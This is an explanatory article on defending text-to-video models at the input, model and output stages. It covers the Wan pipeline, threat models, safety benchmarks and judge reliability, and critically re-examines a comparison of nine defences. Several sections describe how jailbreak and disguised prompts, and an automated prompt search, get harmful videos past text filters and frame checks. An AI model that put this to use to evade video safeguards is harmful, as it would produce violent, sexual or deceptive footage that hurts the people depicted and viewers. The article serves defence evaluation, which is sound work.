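# Defending text-to-video models at the input, the model and the output

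## How does a text-to-video model work, and where can a safeguard act?

A text-to-video (T2V) model generates a short video clip from a written prompt, sometimes with a starting image. OpenAI introduced its model Sora in February 2024, and by the end of that year Kuaishou, Runway, Google and several other companies had released rivals, according to *Wan* (2025), by Alibaba's Wan Team. Most of the commercial systems are closed models. The company sells generation as a service, and outsiders cannot read or change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Alibaba's Wan is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

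The same ability that lets a text-to-video model make an advertisement or a cartoon also lets it make sexual, violent or deceptive footage when someone asks for it, and occasionally when nobody has. Safeguards can act on the prompt, the generator or the finished clip. What they can catch depends largely on the data available at that stage, which may be a sentence, a large block of numbers or a series of pictures.

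### From a sentence to a clip

Wan is a convenient example because its developers have described the whole system in detail. One of their sample requests, translated from Chinese, is "The camera follows a motor-boat chasing dolphins in the sea."

The generator may never receive that sentence. People tend to type short prompts, but the Wan Team trained the model on long, detailed captions, so a language model (Qwen2.5-Plus) first rewrites the request to resemble a caption. Its instructions are to add detail without changing the meaning, and to add actions that suit the subject. The rewritten dolphin request is a paragraph that adds a documentary style, a driver in a life jacket and helmet, a pod leaping from the water, a bright blue sky and a tracking shot. This step is optional, and the basic instructions on the download page for a later version, Wan-AI's *Wan2.2-T2V-A14B*, leave it out.

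A text encoder then converts the words into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The later steps use these embeddings instead of the text.

Wan is a diffusion model, which means it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a video remains. Early diffusion models did this directly on pixels, which *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation at high resolution. Current models work on a latent, a compressed numerical form of the video. Wan's latent has about a quarter as many frames as the video and an eighth of its height and width, with sixteen numbers at each position. A five-second clip of 81 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels shrinks to 21 latent frames of 160 by 90 positions, or about 4.8 million numbers in place of 224 million colour values.

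Removing the noise takes around 50 steps. To train the network, the Wan Team mixed the latent of a real clip, $x_1$, with random noise, $x_0$, in varying proportions, $x_t = t x_1 + (1-t) x_0$, and had the network predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise towards the clip. When a user requests a video, there is no real clip, so the network uses the current noisy latent and the embeddings to estimate the direction. The system moves the latent slightly in that direction, and the cycle repeats. *Count Once, Carry Through* (2026) describes how, in the same family of models, cross-attention links each patch of the picture to the words and self-attention links the patches to one another across space and time. The numbers that pass between the network's layers are its hidden states.

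The frames take shape together, so a moderator cannot review the opening second while the rest of the clip is still being generated. Halfway through, the entire clip is still a noisy latent. Pictures exist only after the last step, when a decoder expands the latent into 81 frames and the service delivers the file.

Some newer systems release a video in parts while still generating the rest. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests a generator that produces its 21 latent frames three at a time and releases each group as soon as the decoder has turned it into pictures. A viewer can watch the beginning before the end exists, so a check that waits for the complete file comes too late. A safeguard for such a system has to judge each group before release, either from its frames or from the hidden states that exist before decoding.

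### The points where a safeguard can stand

| Point in the process | What exists there | What a safeguard can do | Stage | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Clips and captions | Leave out unsafe material | Before any request | Control of training |
| Prompt, before or after rewriting | Text | Block it or reword it | Input | Text only |
| Text encoder | Embeddings | Move them away from an unsafe meaning | Model | The encoder's internals |
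| Noise-removing network, at rest | Weights | Train or edit them so that a subject no longer appears | Model | Weights |
| Noise-removing network, running | Hidden states and latent | Read them for warning signs, or steer them | Model | The running computation |
| Decoder's output | Frames | Classify them and withhold the clip | Output | Finished frames |
| Delivery | Video file | Mark it as AI-generated | After the output check | Control of the service |

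An input-level defence blocks or rewrites the prompt before generation starts. A model-level defence changes the generator's weights, or reads or alters its internal computation while it runs. An output-level defence checks the generated video and withholds it if it fails the check.

Because of the rewriting step, a filter that reads only the user's ten words about dolphins does not check the paragraph that the generator will work from. That paragraph can differ from the prompt in ways that matter for safety, since the rewriter's job includes adding action. An operator who uses a rewriter therefore has reason to check both the user's prompt and the rewritten text.

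Marks of origin serve a different purpose from the other safeguards. They can help viewers recognise synthetic footage, and so avoid being deceived, but they do not prevent a model from generating a violent or sexual clip. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) distinguishes watermarks, which a developer can embed in the initial noise or through the decoder, from signed credentials attached to the content.

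The three-stage scheme comes from research on language models, which sorted defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to obtain harmful output despite the safeguards) by whether they act on the prompt, the model or the reply. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to systems that handle images, audio and video, using four levels: input, encoder, generator and output. *T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, April 2025; published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2026) returned to three stages for text-to-video models and credited the language-model work.

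A three-level scheme groups the text encoder with the generator, while a four-level scheme counts it separately. Grouping them makes sense in terms of access, because a company that keeps its model closed normally exposes neither. However, it also puts methods with different requirements at the same level. Of the three model-level methods that Liang and colleagues compared, two require further training of the generator. The third, SAFREE, needs no training but requires access to both the text encoder and the noise-removal process. None of the six input-level and output-level methods needs access to the generator, though some of the output checks require the operator to train a separate classifier.

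### Who can use which stage

The provider of a closed model can place safeguards at every stage. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes one example. The company filtered the training data and ran classifiers on incoming text and images. After generation, it scanned video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts, and a model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies helped decide what to block. The company also attached signed metadata and put a visible moving watermark on downloaded videos. These are past practices, as the Sora product has been unavailable since April 26, 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

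A developer who builds on a provider's interface can see and change much less of the system. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* for its Veo model describe how to recognise when a filter has acted. An error message means that a filter has blocked the request, and a response with fewer videos than requested means that a filter has withheld some of the output. A numerical code may indicate the category, such as violence or the likeness of a celebrity. Synthesia, which offers Veo 3 inside its own product, tells customers in a help page by Farley, *Why was my AI generated asset blocked?*, that the provider makes the decision, that Synthesia may be unable to give the reason, and that its staff cannot override it. Such a developer can still add a prompt filter before the provider's and a video classifier after it. Both would be model-agnostic defences, which need only the prompt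 and the video and so can work with any generator.

A person who runs open weights can apply safeguards at every stage or leave them all out. Prompt filters and video classifiers are separate programs that the user does not have to run. The downloaded model does retain the effects of whatever the publisher did to the weights, including its choice of training data. The Wan Team, for example, scored its candidate data for sexual and other inappropriate content and filtered it by those scores. Signed credentials do not help much either, because they cover only the systems that sign.

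Test results are consistent with this. The open models in *VMDT* (2025) consistently generated harmful content with no refusal or filtering, while two closed services, Luma and Nova Reel, had partial safeguards that failed in several critical categories. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), which supplies a starting image along with the prompt, also found commercial models safer than open ones. However, these comparisons are between unfiltered generators and filtered ones, so they do not show that the closed generators themselves are less capable of producing harm.

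### What counts as a harmful video

A threat model is a statement of whom a defence is meant to stop and what would count as their success. Liang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing of the model's weights or its filters. The attacker can write any prompt, watch what comes back, revise the wording and try again. To succeed, the prompt has to get past the filter on the text, and the resulting video has to be harmful in the following sense:

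$$\exists\, t \in \{1,\dots,T\}: \quad R(v_t) \ge \tau$$

Here $v_t$ is frame $t$ of a video with $T$ frames, $R$ gives a frame a risk score, and $\tau$ is a threshold. A video counts as harmful if at least one frame's score reaches the threshold. The rule is strict in that a single frame, which lasts a sixteenth of a second in Wan's output, is enough. It suits nudity or gore, which a still picture can show. But the threat model assumes that somebody set out to obtain the harm, and the formula assumes that the harm is visible in an individual frame, and either assumption can be wrong for video.

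*TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a prompt-rewriting defence, illustrates the problem with the request "two men in a heated argument in a parking lot". A keyword filter would find nothing to block, and the user may want only a tense scene. An image generator could show just the argument, but a video generator has to fill several seconds with what plausibly happens next, which is aggressive gestures and perhaps a fight. Zou and colleagues call this temporally emergent risk, meaning harm that the prompt does not state and that appears as the generated events unfold.

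There is some evidence that unrequested harm of this kind is common in risky settings. Cao and colleagues' streaming tests included plainly benign requests set in domains where things can go wrong, and an automatic judge flagged harm in 23.8% of the resulting videos (95% interval about 17% to 32%). The same judge flagged harm in 2.7% of videos from ordinary benign requests, which the researchers treat as its false-alarm rate. The 23.8% figure comes from one small generator and covers unrequested harm whenever it begins, so it does not measure how often arguments turn into fights. Even so, a threat model limited to hostile users would miss these cases.

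If a rewriter first expands the car-park request into a full paragraph, as in a system like Wan's, it may add the quarrel's escalation to the text. A filter placed after the rewriter would then have a chance of catching it. If the paragraph still describes only an argument, the generator adds the escalation and the harm doesn't appear in any text.

The car-park example is a weaker objection to the formula than to prompt filters. If the clip ends with a clearly visible punch, at least one frame shows it, and a good enough $R$ will flag that frame. But checking frames one at a time can miss the shove. One frame shows two men standing close together, and a later one shows a man off balance a step further back. Either frame could come from a harmless scene, and only the movement between them makes it an assault. Zou and colleagues make the same point about shouting that turns into shoving, where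 the start and the end may each look benign alone. They therefore keep the single-frame test, add a test on sequences of consecutive frames, $v_{t_1}, \dots, v_{t_2}$, and count a video as unsafe if either test is positive.

Changing the threshold can't fix the single-frame rule for such cases, because reordering the frames leaves every score unchanged. People do respond to the order. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 110 participants would have blocked 70.6% of a set of clips that had passed a frame-by-frame check, but only 16.0% of the same clips with their frames shuffled. Testing sequences is more work, however, because a clip of 81 frames contains 3,321 different runs of one or more consecutive frames, and the judge has to be able to follow movement.

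## How is a defence tested, and what can its score hide?

To test a defence, researchers run harmful prompts through a generator with the defence off and then on, and compare how many harmful videos come out. The result depends on the prompts they choose and on who or what judges the videos.

### Prompts and judges

Much of the research draws on one set of prompts, *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). It began with 12 categories of harm, based on AI companies' usage policies and a survey of safety practitioners, and the final version has 14. Five cover disturbing or explicit content: pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore and disturbing scenes. Four are grouped as legal (public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity and copyright) and two as societal (illegal activities and misinformation).

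The other three categories cover harm over time, which the first version had treated as a single category. In "sequential action", each frame looks innocent but the action does not, as when a menacing figure keeps edging closer. In "dynamic variation", a person or object turns into something offensive. "Coherent contextual" harm comes from linking separate elements, as when a billboard shows an obscenity one half at a time.

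The final set has 5,151 prompts. Over half come from existing collections, including 1,787 people had written for video generators. GPT-4 wrote another 1,558, and the remaining 752 come from jailbreak methods aimed at diffusion models. The prompts are all older than most of the defences that researchers now test on them. A good score therefore shows that a defence copes with known attacks, but an attacker who studies the defence may do better.

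Miao and colleagues tested nine generators on 689 of the prompts. Their judge was GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images. It received one frame per second of video, the original prompt and a definition of the harm, and gave a rating from 0% to 100%. They counted a video as harmful if its rating was above 50%. Sixty volunteers also watched the full videos, and at least three people rated each one.

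The correlation between GPT-4o and the volunteers averaged 0.775, out of a maximum of 1. It was highest for public figures (0.896) and lowest for coherent contextual harm (0.627). Miao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a reasonable judge for large tests, but two judges can correlate well and still report quite different rates of harm. In the coherent contextual category, GPT-4o reported more harm than the volunteers did for all nine generators. For Pika, a commercial service, GPT-4o's rate was 43.1% and the volunteers' was 18.1%.

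Two larger datasets supply labelled videos. *SafeSora* (Dai, Chen and colleagues) contains 57,333 generated videos from 14,711 prompts, with labels for 12 kinds of harm and 51,691 human comparisons between pairs of videos. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) provides about two million real and generated videos in six categories of harm. Several AI models discussed each SafeWatch label until they agreed, and people checked samples.

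Newer benchmarks cover some of what these leave out. *SafeGen-Bench* pairs 392 prompts with starting images, and *VMDT* includes physical harm, such as flashing that can trigger epileptic seizures.

### The usual measures

Liang and colleagues used six measures in their comparison of defences, and other studies report some of the same ones.

| Measure | What it records | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of test prompts that still yield a video judged harmful | Lower |
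| Judge's risk score | A language model's rating of how unsafe the videos are | Lower |
| Human score | People's rating of how unsafe the videos are | Lower |
| Similarity to the prompt | How well the frames match the text, according to CLIP, a network that compares pictures with words | Higher |
| Temporal consistency | Smooth motion, without flicker or skipped frames | Higher |
| Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) | Gap between a group of generated videos and a group of real ones | Lower |

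To calculate FVD, researchers pass both groups of videos through I3D, a network trained to recognise actions, which turns each video into a list of numbers. They then compare the averages of those lists, $\mu_r$ for real videos and $\mu_g$ for generated ones, and the covariances, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$, which describe how the numbers vary together:

$$\mathrm{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

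Safety scores should be reported with quality scores because a poor generator can look safe. In Miao and colleagues' test, Open-Sora-Plan had the lowest average rate of harm, 22.3%, even though it is an open model with no means of detecting unsafe content. It often failed to generate what the prompt described. A defence that damages a generator could lower its attack success rate in the same way.

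ASR also combines two events, the safeguard letting a request through and the generator then producing the harm. *VMDT* reports them separately. Luma, a closed service, let through 58% of openly harmful prompts and 92% of disguised ones. Yet the share of harmful videos was lower for disguised prompts (14%, against 19% for open ones), probably because the disguised scenes were harder to generate. Someone who saw only the shares of harmful videos might think that Luma handled disguised prompts better.

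### Chance

A number called the seed determines the random noise from which generation starts, so the same prompt can give a harmful clip with one seed and a harmless clip with another. In their study of harm that frame-by-frame checks miss, Cao and colleagues found that two seeds gave different outcomes for 32% of the harmful concepts they tried.

They also built an automatic search for prompts that would get harmful motion past such a check. For each concept, the search tried 13 prompts and kept the best. On the seed used to select them, the chosen prompts succeeded for 46.7% of 60 concepts, compared with 11.7% for the unmodified prompts. On fresh seeds, with 123 concepts, only 7.5% of clips from the chosen prompts succeeded, compared with 5.3% for the unmodified prompts.

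Most of the apparent success can come from repeated tries. If each clip has a probability $p$ of succeeding and the search keeps the best of $K$ independent clips, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.075$, the chance that at least one clip succeeds is 37% for 6 clips, 64% for 13 and 96% for 40, even if the search never improves a prompt. The observed 46.7% is below the 64% for 13 clips, which would be expected if attacks on some concepts almost never succeed, because extra tries on those concepts add little.

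The 46.7% is still meaningful for an attacker who can generate 13 clips and keep the worst one, because the extra tries help. But it is misleading as the success rate of a single prompt, which matters for a service that limits attempts. Cao and colleagues warn that published rates of 55% to 69% for similar searches could be inflated in the same way.

Chance can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose each prompt in a set yields a harmful clip half the time, and a tester keeps only the prompts that did so on the first try. On a second run, about half of those would yield harmless clips even without a defence, so a useless defence switched on for that run would appear to halve the ASR. To avoid this, the tester can run the generator on several fresh seeds, both with and without the defence.

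Small samples add more noise. Liang and colleagues used 280 jailbreak prompts, 20 from each category. For an attack success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points on the full set and about 22 points within a single category.

### Blind spots that judge and detector share

If a detector that looks only at still frames misses a shove, a judge that looks only at still frames may miss it too, and the test then counts the video as safe. Testing more prompts doesn't average out these errors.

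Sometimes the judge and the detector are the same model. In the seed experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged the clips, guided the search and served as the proposed detector. Cao and colleagues checked its labels against people's. With the frames in order, people confirmed 87% of the clips it had labelled harmful. But the model was much less sensitive to frame order than people were. With the frames shuffled, it still labelled 54% of the clips harmful, while a majority of viewers did so for only 11%.

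The streaming study by Cao and colleagues has a similar overlap, because a video model that helped label the harm was also one of the detectors under test. The researchers therefore relabelled 4,193 short segments with the *SafeWatch* model, which shares no components or training data with the first set of labellers. The share labelled harmful fell from 38.1% to 22.0%, but the defences kept the same ranking, which a human audit also supported. The study's ranking is therefore more trustworthy than its absolute rates.

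*Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate sound and video together, shows how much the choice of judge matters. Three automatic judges all agreed on only 62.3% of 32,592 outputs. Human inspectors also found harm that the judges had missed, some in on-screen text and some in the combination of sound and picture.

GPT-4o, which judged the videos for Miao and colleagues, Liang and colleagues and *VMDT*, recognises some harms less well than others. Chen and colleagues asked it to identify which of six policies a generated video broke. It was right for 85.8% of the sexual videos but only 15.7% of those with misinformation. Choosing among six policies is harder than checking for one harm that the tester has already defined, so these figures probably understate GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge. But they suggest that a low ASR for misinformation is less trustworthy than a low ASR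 for nudity.

A judge's mistakes matter most when a defence works well. In *VMDT*, GPT-4o agreed with people about 86% of the time. Suppose, as an illustration, that it is wrong 14% of the time on both harmful and harmless videos, and that a defence has cut the true rate of harm to 5%. The measured ASR would be

$$0.05 \times 0.86 + 0.95 \times 0.14 = 17.6\%$$

and about three-quarters of the supposed failures would be harmless videos.

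### Prompts that name the harm

A text filter catches unsafe prompts more easily when they name the harm. In the streaming study, a language model acting as a filter blocked 366 of 374 unsafe prompts that named the harm (97.9%), but only 21.8% of 509 prompts that did not. It blocked 37.3% of prompts that implied the harm and 8.3% of those that built it up from separate elements.

An automatic judge found harm in 21.2% of the videos from this set, which also included some plainly benign requests, so the low figures do not mean that the other 78% of prompts led to harm. But the contrast shows how much a filter's score depends on the wording of the test prompts. Someone who tested the filter only on the first set would think that the problem of unsafe prompts was nearly solved.

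Commercial safeguards also do worse on disguised prompts. Amazon's video model Nova Reel let through 19% of the openly harmful prompts in *VMDT* and 54% of the disguised ones. Liang and colleagues similarly found that a simple keyword filter on Open-Sora, an open model, cut the attack success rate by about 18 percentage points on openly harmful descriptions from *SafeWatch*, but by only 11 points on jailbreak prompts from *T2VSafetyBench*.

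### Harmless requests and base rates

*T2VSafetyBench* contains only harmful prompts, so a service that refused every request would get a perfect score on it. To detect over-blocking, testers also need harmless prompts and a count of how many the defence refuses. Liang and colleagues ran 300 harmless prompts, but their main comparison reports only the quality of the resulting videos. If a filter refuses one harmless prompt in ten and the tester averages quality over the remaining videos, the score may not change.

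The choice of harmless prompts also affects how often a filter appears to block safe requests. The filter in the streaming study blocked none of 225 ordinary benign requests, but 20.8% of benign requests set in risky domains. It blocked prompts with a hidden unsafe aim at nearly the same rate, so it could barely tell these two groups apart. Some of the blocks on benign requests in risky domains may have been useful, since nearly a quarter of the videos in that group turned out harmful. *SafeWatch* deliberately includes "hard benign" videos, which people easily recognise as safe but a classifier may not.

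Even a small false-alarm rate can cause many wrongful blocks if unsafe requests are rare. For example, a hypothetical service receives a million requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is unsafe. If its filter catches 95% of the unsafe requests (its recall) and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones, it blocks 950 unsafe requests and 49,950 harmless ones.

| | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,000 | 950 |
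| Harmless | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,900 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 blocks (about 2%) are correct. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

Research datasets contain far more unsafe prompts than this. In *SafeSora*, Dai and colleagues classed 48.6% of the prompts as potentially harmful. With that mix, the same filter's precision (the share of its blocks that are correct) would be about 95%. Precision measured in a balanced test therefore does not apply to a public service.

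Confirming a very low false-alarm rate also takes many harmless prompts. A filter that wrongly blocks 1.3% of ordinary requests would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of letting through all 225 harmless prompts in the streaming study. On the imaginary service, with the same 95% recall, only about 7% of the requests that filter blocked would be harmful.

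## How did nine defences compare on the same models?

Liang and colleagues ran nine defences, three from each stage, on CogVideoX, an open-weight model from 2024, using the same prompts for each defence. They measured harm with 280 jailbreak prompts from the benchmark by Miao and colleagues, and quality with 300 harmless prompts from MSVD, a collection of descriptions of everyday clips. They then repeated the test on Open-Sora with eight of the nine defences. This early comparison dates from the first months of 2025, and newer models have since overtaken both generators.

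The nine defences work as follows.

- Keyword list (input): blocks any prompt that contains a word from a list of sensitive terms.
- Toxic-BERT (input): a language model scores how toxic the prompt is, from 0 to 1, and the filter blocks it at 0.5 or above.
- Word splitting (input): puts a symbol such as a hyphen inside each sensitive word and sends the altered prompt to the generator.
- Adversarial training (model): trains the generator to answer harmful prompts with a warning screen.
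- Unlearning (model): trains the generator to do badly at reproducing harmful clips.
- SAFREE (model): leaves the weights alone and filters harmful concepts out of the embeddings and latents during generation.
- Frame classifier (output): checks ten evenly spaced frames and rejects the clip if any of them looks unsafe.
- Caption analysis (output): one model describes the clip in words, and another rejects it if the description probably belongs to a harmful category or seems evasive.
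- GPT-4o review (output): GPT-4o looks at one frame per second and gives a risk score, and the system rejects the clip at 0.6 or above.

| Defence | ASR, CogVideoX | FVD, CogVideoX | ASR, Open-Sora | FVD, Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 474.6 | 52.9% | 639.1 |
| Keyword list | 44.1% | 473.5 | 42.1% | 643.2 |
| Toxic-BERT | 54.5% | 48.5 (probably a misprint) | 52.9% | 645.9 |
| Word splitting | 47.3% | 482.3 | 52.1% | 632.3 |
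| Adversarial training | 0.0% | 1268.0 | 34.3% | 747.1 |
| Unlearning | 0.1% | 1469.5 | 45.2% | 919.4 |
| SAFREE | 55.3% | 474.6 | not run | not run |
| Frame classifier | 54.9% | 485.2 | 43.8% | 699.6 |
| Caption analysis | 53.9% | 476.1 | 48.5% | 687.5 |
| GPT-4o review | 47.2% | 473.2 | 41.9% | 635.8 |

On CogVideoX, seven of the nine defences left the attack success rate at 44% or higher. The other two cut it to about zero but badly damaged the generator. With only 280 prompts, the three-point gap between the keyword list and GPT-4o review is weak evidence that one works better than the other. The figures are probably averages over several runs, because the rate for unlearning is 0.1%, and a single harmful clip in 280 would be 0.36%.

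### Text filters

The best filter, the keyword list, removed only about a fifth of the harmful videos on each open model. Liang and colleagues conclude that jailbreak prompts contain recognisable cues which current filters fail to use. But the filters could also have failed because the prompts contain few such cues, and these results do not show which explanation is correct.

The researchers also tested the six input-level and output-level defences on three commercial services. The table below shows the share of harmful videos each defence removed, calculated as the fall in ASR divided by the undefended ASR.

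| Defence | CogVideoX | Open-Sora | Pika | Luma | Kling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 21% | 20% | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| Toxic-BERT | 2% | 0% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Word splitting | 15% | 2% | 18% | 13% | 14% |
| Frame classifier | 1% | 17% | 7% | 15% | 0% |
| Caption analysis | 3% | 8% | 4% | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4o review | 15% | 21% | 9% | 20% | 2% |

Liang and colleagues write that most defences became much less effective on Kling, which is true of the output checks but not of the keyword list. The list removed a quarter of the harmful videos on all three services. Kling's ASR was still 56.6% with the list because it had started at 75.5%.

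Toxic-BERT removed 18% of the harm on the services and almost none on the open models, which is harder to explain because it makes the same decision about a prompt whichever generator is behind it. Perhaps the open models could not turn the prompts it blocked into harmful clips. Or the two tests may have used different prompts, since the paper does not report how many prompts were used on the services or how they were selected.

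The weak result on the open models is also surprising because Miao and colleagues chose about a third of the benchmark's prompts from ones that had scored above 0.8 on Detoxify, the toolkit that includes Toxic-BERT. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 should block most of those. The 280 test prompts may have come mainly from the benchmark's jailbreak section, where one of the attack methods is designed to keep Detoxify scores low.

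A later test reversed the ranking of the two filters. Zou and colleagues ran 700 prompts from the same benchmark on newer services, using plainly worded prompts instead of jailbreaks. On Veo 3.1, Toxic-BERT cut the ASR from 70.3% to 34.6%, and a keyword list cut it to 58.7%. On Sora 2, Toxic-BERT cut it from 90.7% to 68.3%, and the keyword list cut it to 82.4%. Which filter is better seems to depend on the prompts, and possibly on the keyword list used.

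### Checks on the finished clip

The paper attributes the weak output checks to harmful content appearing in only a few frames, which a check that samples frames tends to miss. This can happen, but it is unlikely to explain these results. The GPT-4o judge received one frame per second, or about five frames of a five-second clip, while the frame classifier received ten. Harm that appeared in the judge's frames was therefore probably not too brief to appear in the classifier's. Liang and colleagues also did not count the harmful frames in each clip, which would have tested their explanation directly.

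A simpler possibility is that the classifier was built to detect the wrong kinds of content. It was an off-the-shelf detector of "not safe for work" images, which usually means sexual images, and only two of the benchmark's 14 categories are sexual. A frame classifier trained on weapons, gore and hate symbols might have done much better with the same ten frames. The share of harmful videos the checker removed ranged from 17% on Open-Sora to almost none on Kling, which suggests that the look of a generator's output matters too.

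The result for GPT-4o review is puzzling for a different reason, because GPT-4o was also the judge. The benchmark's instructions describe ratings of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. On that scale, the judge's usual threshold (above 50%) and the defence's threshold (60% or more) select the same clips. If both used the same instructions, the review should have caught nearly every clip that the judge later rated harmful, but the ASR fell only from 55.6% to 47.2%.

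The defence may have had vaguer instructions than the judge, without the original prompt and definition of the harm that the judge receives. GPT-4o's ratings can also vary from run to run, although that alone would hardly explain so large a gap. Until someone explains the gap, the 47.2% is poor evidence of what a well-instructed reviewer could do.

### SAFREE

SAFREE made almost no difference on CogVideoX. The ASR was 55.3%, compared with 55.6% without a defence, and the FVD matched the undefended model's to one decimal place. This suggests that SAFREE barely changed the videos, which could be because it is ineffective on this model or because it was set up incorrectly. *ConceptGuard* (2025) also reports that SAFREE failed on CogVideoX, but it tested the model with a starting image as well as a prompt. SAFREE was not designed for that task, as it works only from the text and cannot detect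 a risk in the image.

### The two trained defences

Both trained defences used the same 600 pairs of prompts and videos. Half were harmless prompts with matching clips from a public dataset. The other half were harmful prompts with harmful clips that CogVideoX generated. Of these harmful prompts, 280 came from the benchmark and 20 from SAFREE's dataset.

Adversarial training replaces each harmful clip with a warning screen, $v^{\text{safe}}$, and then solves

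$$\min_{\theta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,v)}\big[\mathcal{L}(G(x;\theta),v)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x',v^{\text{safe}})}\big[\max_{\tilde{x}'\in\mathcal{A}(x')}\mathcal{L}(G(\tilde{x}';\theta),v^{\text{safe}})\big]\Big\}$$

The model's weights are $\theta$, and $G(x;\theta)$ is the video it generates from prompt $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that video is from the target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training pairs. The first term keeps the generated video close to the real clip $v$ when the prompt is harmless. The second term uses a set of variants, $\mathcal{A}(x')$, each of which changes one word of a harmful prompt $x'$. Training reduces the loss on the variant whose video is furthest from the warning screen.

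To find these variants, the researchers replaced a random word with one from a dictionary of more than 80 sensitive terms. According to the main text, they kept a replacement if it lowered the loss, but according to the supplement, they kept it if it raised the loss. Only the supplement's version matches the formula. Either way, the search is limited because swapping in a sensitive term usually makes a prompt more explicit, while a jailbreak is normally meant to hide its purpose.

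Unlearning keeps the harmful clips, $v'$, and reverses the sign of their loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,v)}\big[\mathcal{L}(G(x;\theta),v)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x',v')}\big[\mathcal{L}(G(x';\theta),v')\big]\Big\}$$

The model now improves its total by doing well on harmless clips and badly on harmful ones. The loss on harmless clips can't go below zero, but the loss on harmful clips can keep growing. If both start at 0.1, perfect performance on harmless clips would improve the total by 0.1, while raising the harmful loss to 10 would improve it by 9.9. Training can therefore keep improving the total through destructive changes, even when they also ruin harmless videos, which depend on many of the same weights.

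Adversarial training and unlearning severely damaged CogVideoX. FVD rose to 2.7 times its original value with adversarial training and 3.1 times with unlearning. Similarity to the harmless prompts fell from 0.299 to 0.145 and 0.157 respectively, so the videos matched users' requests much less closely. An ASR of zero means little for a generator this badly damaged. Temporal consistency rose slightly despite the damage, perhaps because a warning screen or a blur is very smooth.

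On Open-Sora, the same two methods did less damage but prevented less harm. FVD rose by 17% with adversarial training and 44% with unlearning, and similarity to the prompt did not fall. The 17% may be partly noise, because FVD was also 9% higher with the frame classifier, which does not alter any video. Either the classifier withheld some of the harmless clips or the estimate varies that much with 300 clips. The source of the harmful clips could be one reason unlearning had a smaller effect. If the researchers reused the clips from CogVideoX, they were teaching Open-Sora to avoid videos it might never have made.

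Liang and colleagues conclude that changing the model is effective in theory but too damaging in practice. Their experiment supports a narrower claim about this recipe, which had several features likely to cause damage:

- It used only 300 harmless clips to preserve everything else the model could do, and ran for 100 rounds. If each round covered the full set, the model saw every clip 100 times and could easily have overfitted.
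- In adversarial training, half of the pairs had the same warning screen as their target, which may have taught the model to show it too often.
- The supplement's pseudocode for unlearning leaves out the harmless term altogether. If the researchers ran it that way, nothing in the training protected ordinary videos.

The paper does not vary any of these, so its results don't show how much of the damage a larger dataset or a limit on the harmful loss would have prevented. Later erasure methods use different objectives, so these results may not apply to them.

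### Did the test reuse training prompts?

The researchers drew 280 training prompts and 280 test prompts at random from the same benchmark, and they do not state in the paper or its supplement that they kept the two sets apart. Two independent random draws of 280 from all 5,151 prompts would share about 15. If both came from the benchmark's 689-prompt subset, they would share about 114. Because the two sets are the same size, they could even be identical. Any overlap would favour the two trained defences, because the other seven were not trained on these prompts.

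Liang and colleagues ran a second test with 50 harmful descriptions from the SafeWatch dataset. On CogVideoX, the ASR fell from 47.8% to 5.0% with adversarial training and to zero with unlearning. Reused prompts therefore can't be the main reason for the near-zero rates, although a generator that no longer worked for any prompt would produce the same result.

Open-Sora is more informative because it still worked. If the trained defences had mostly memorised their prompts, they should have done worse on SafeWatch than on the benchmark. Adversarial training did, removing 21% of the harm on SafeWatch and 35% on the benchmark, but unlearning did better, removing 36% on SafeWatch and 15% on the benchmark. With 50 prompts, the margin of error on each ASR is about 14 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from no memorisation to a good deal of it.

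### Cost and deployment

The next table gives the researchers' ratings of how practical each defence is and the times they measured on one H100, a data-centre processor. The times come from the researchers' table because they matched some of them to the wrong methods in their text.

| Defence | Can be added to a closed model | Rated overhead | Measured time per clip | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
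| Keyword list | Yes | Low | 0.001 s | None |
| Toxic-BERT | Yes | Medium | 0.03 s | None |
| Word splitting | Yes | Low | 0.05 s | None |
| Adversarial training | No | Not rated | 0 s | 12.2 hours |
| Unlearning | No | Not rated | 0 s | 11.5 hours |
| SAFREE | No | Medium | 545 s | None |
| Frame classifier | Yes | Medium | 3.3 s | None |
| Caption analysis | Yes | Low | 4.3 s | None |
| GPT-4o review | Yes | High | 5.2 s | None |

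The ratings do not always match the measurements. Caption analysis is rated "low" for overhead but took longer than the frame classifier, which is rated "medium". The researchers also classed the two trained defences as unsuitable for real-time use, even though they add no time after training.

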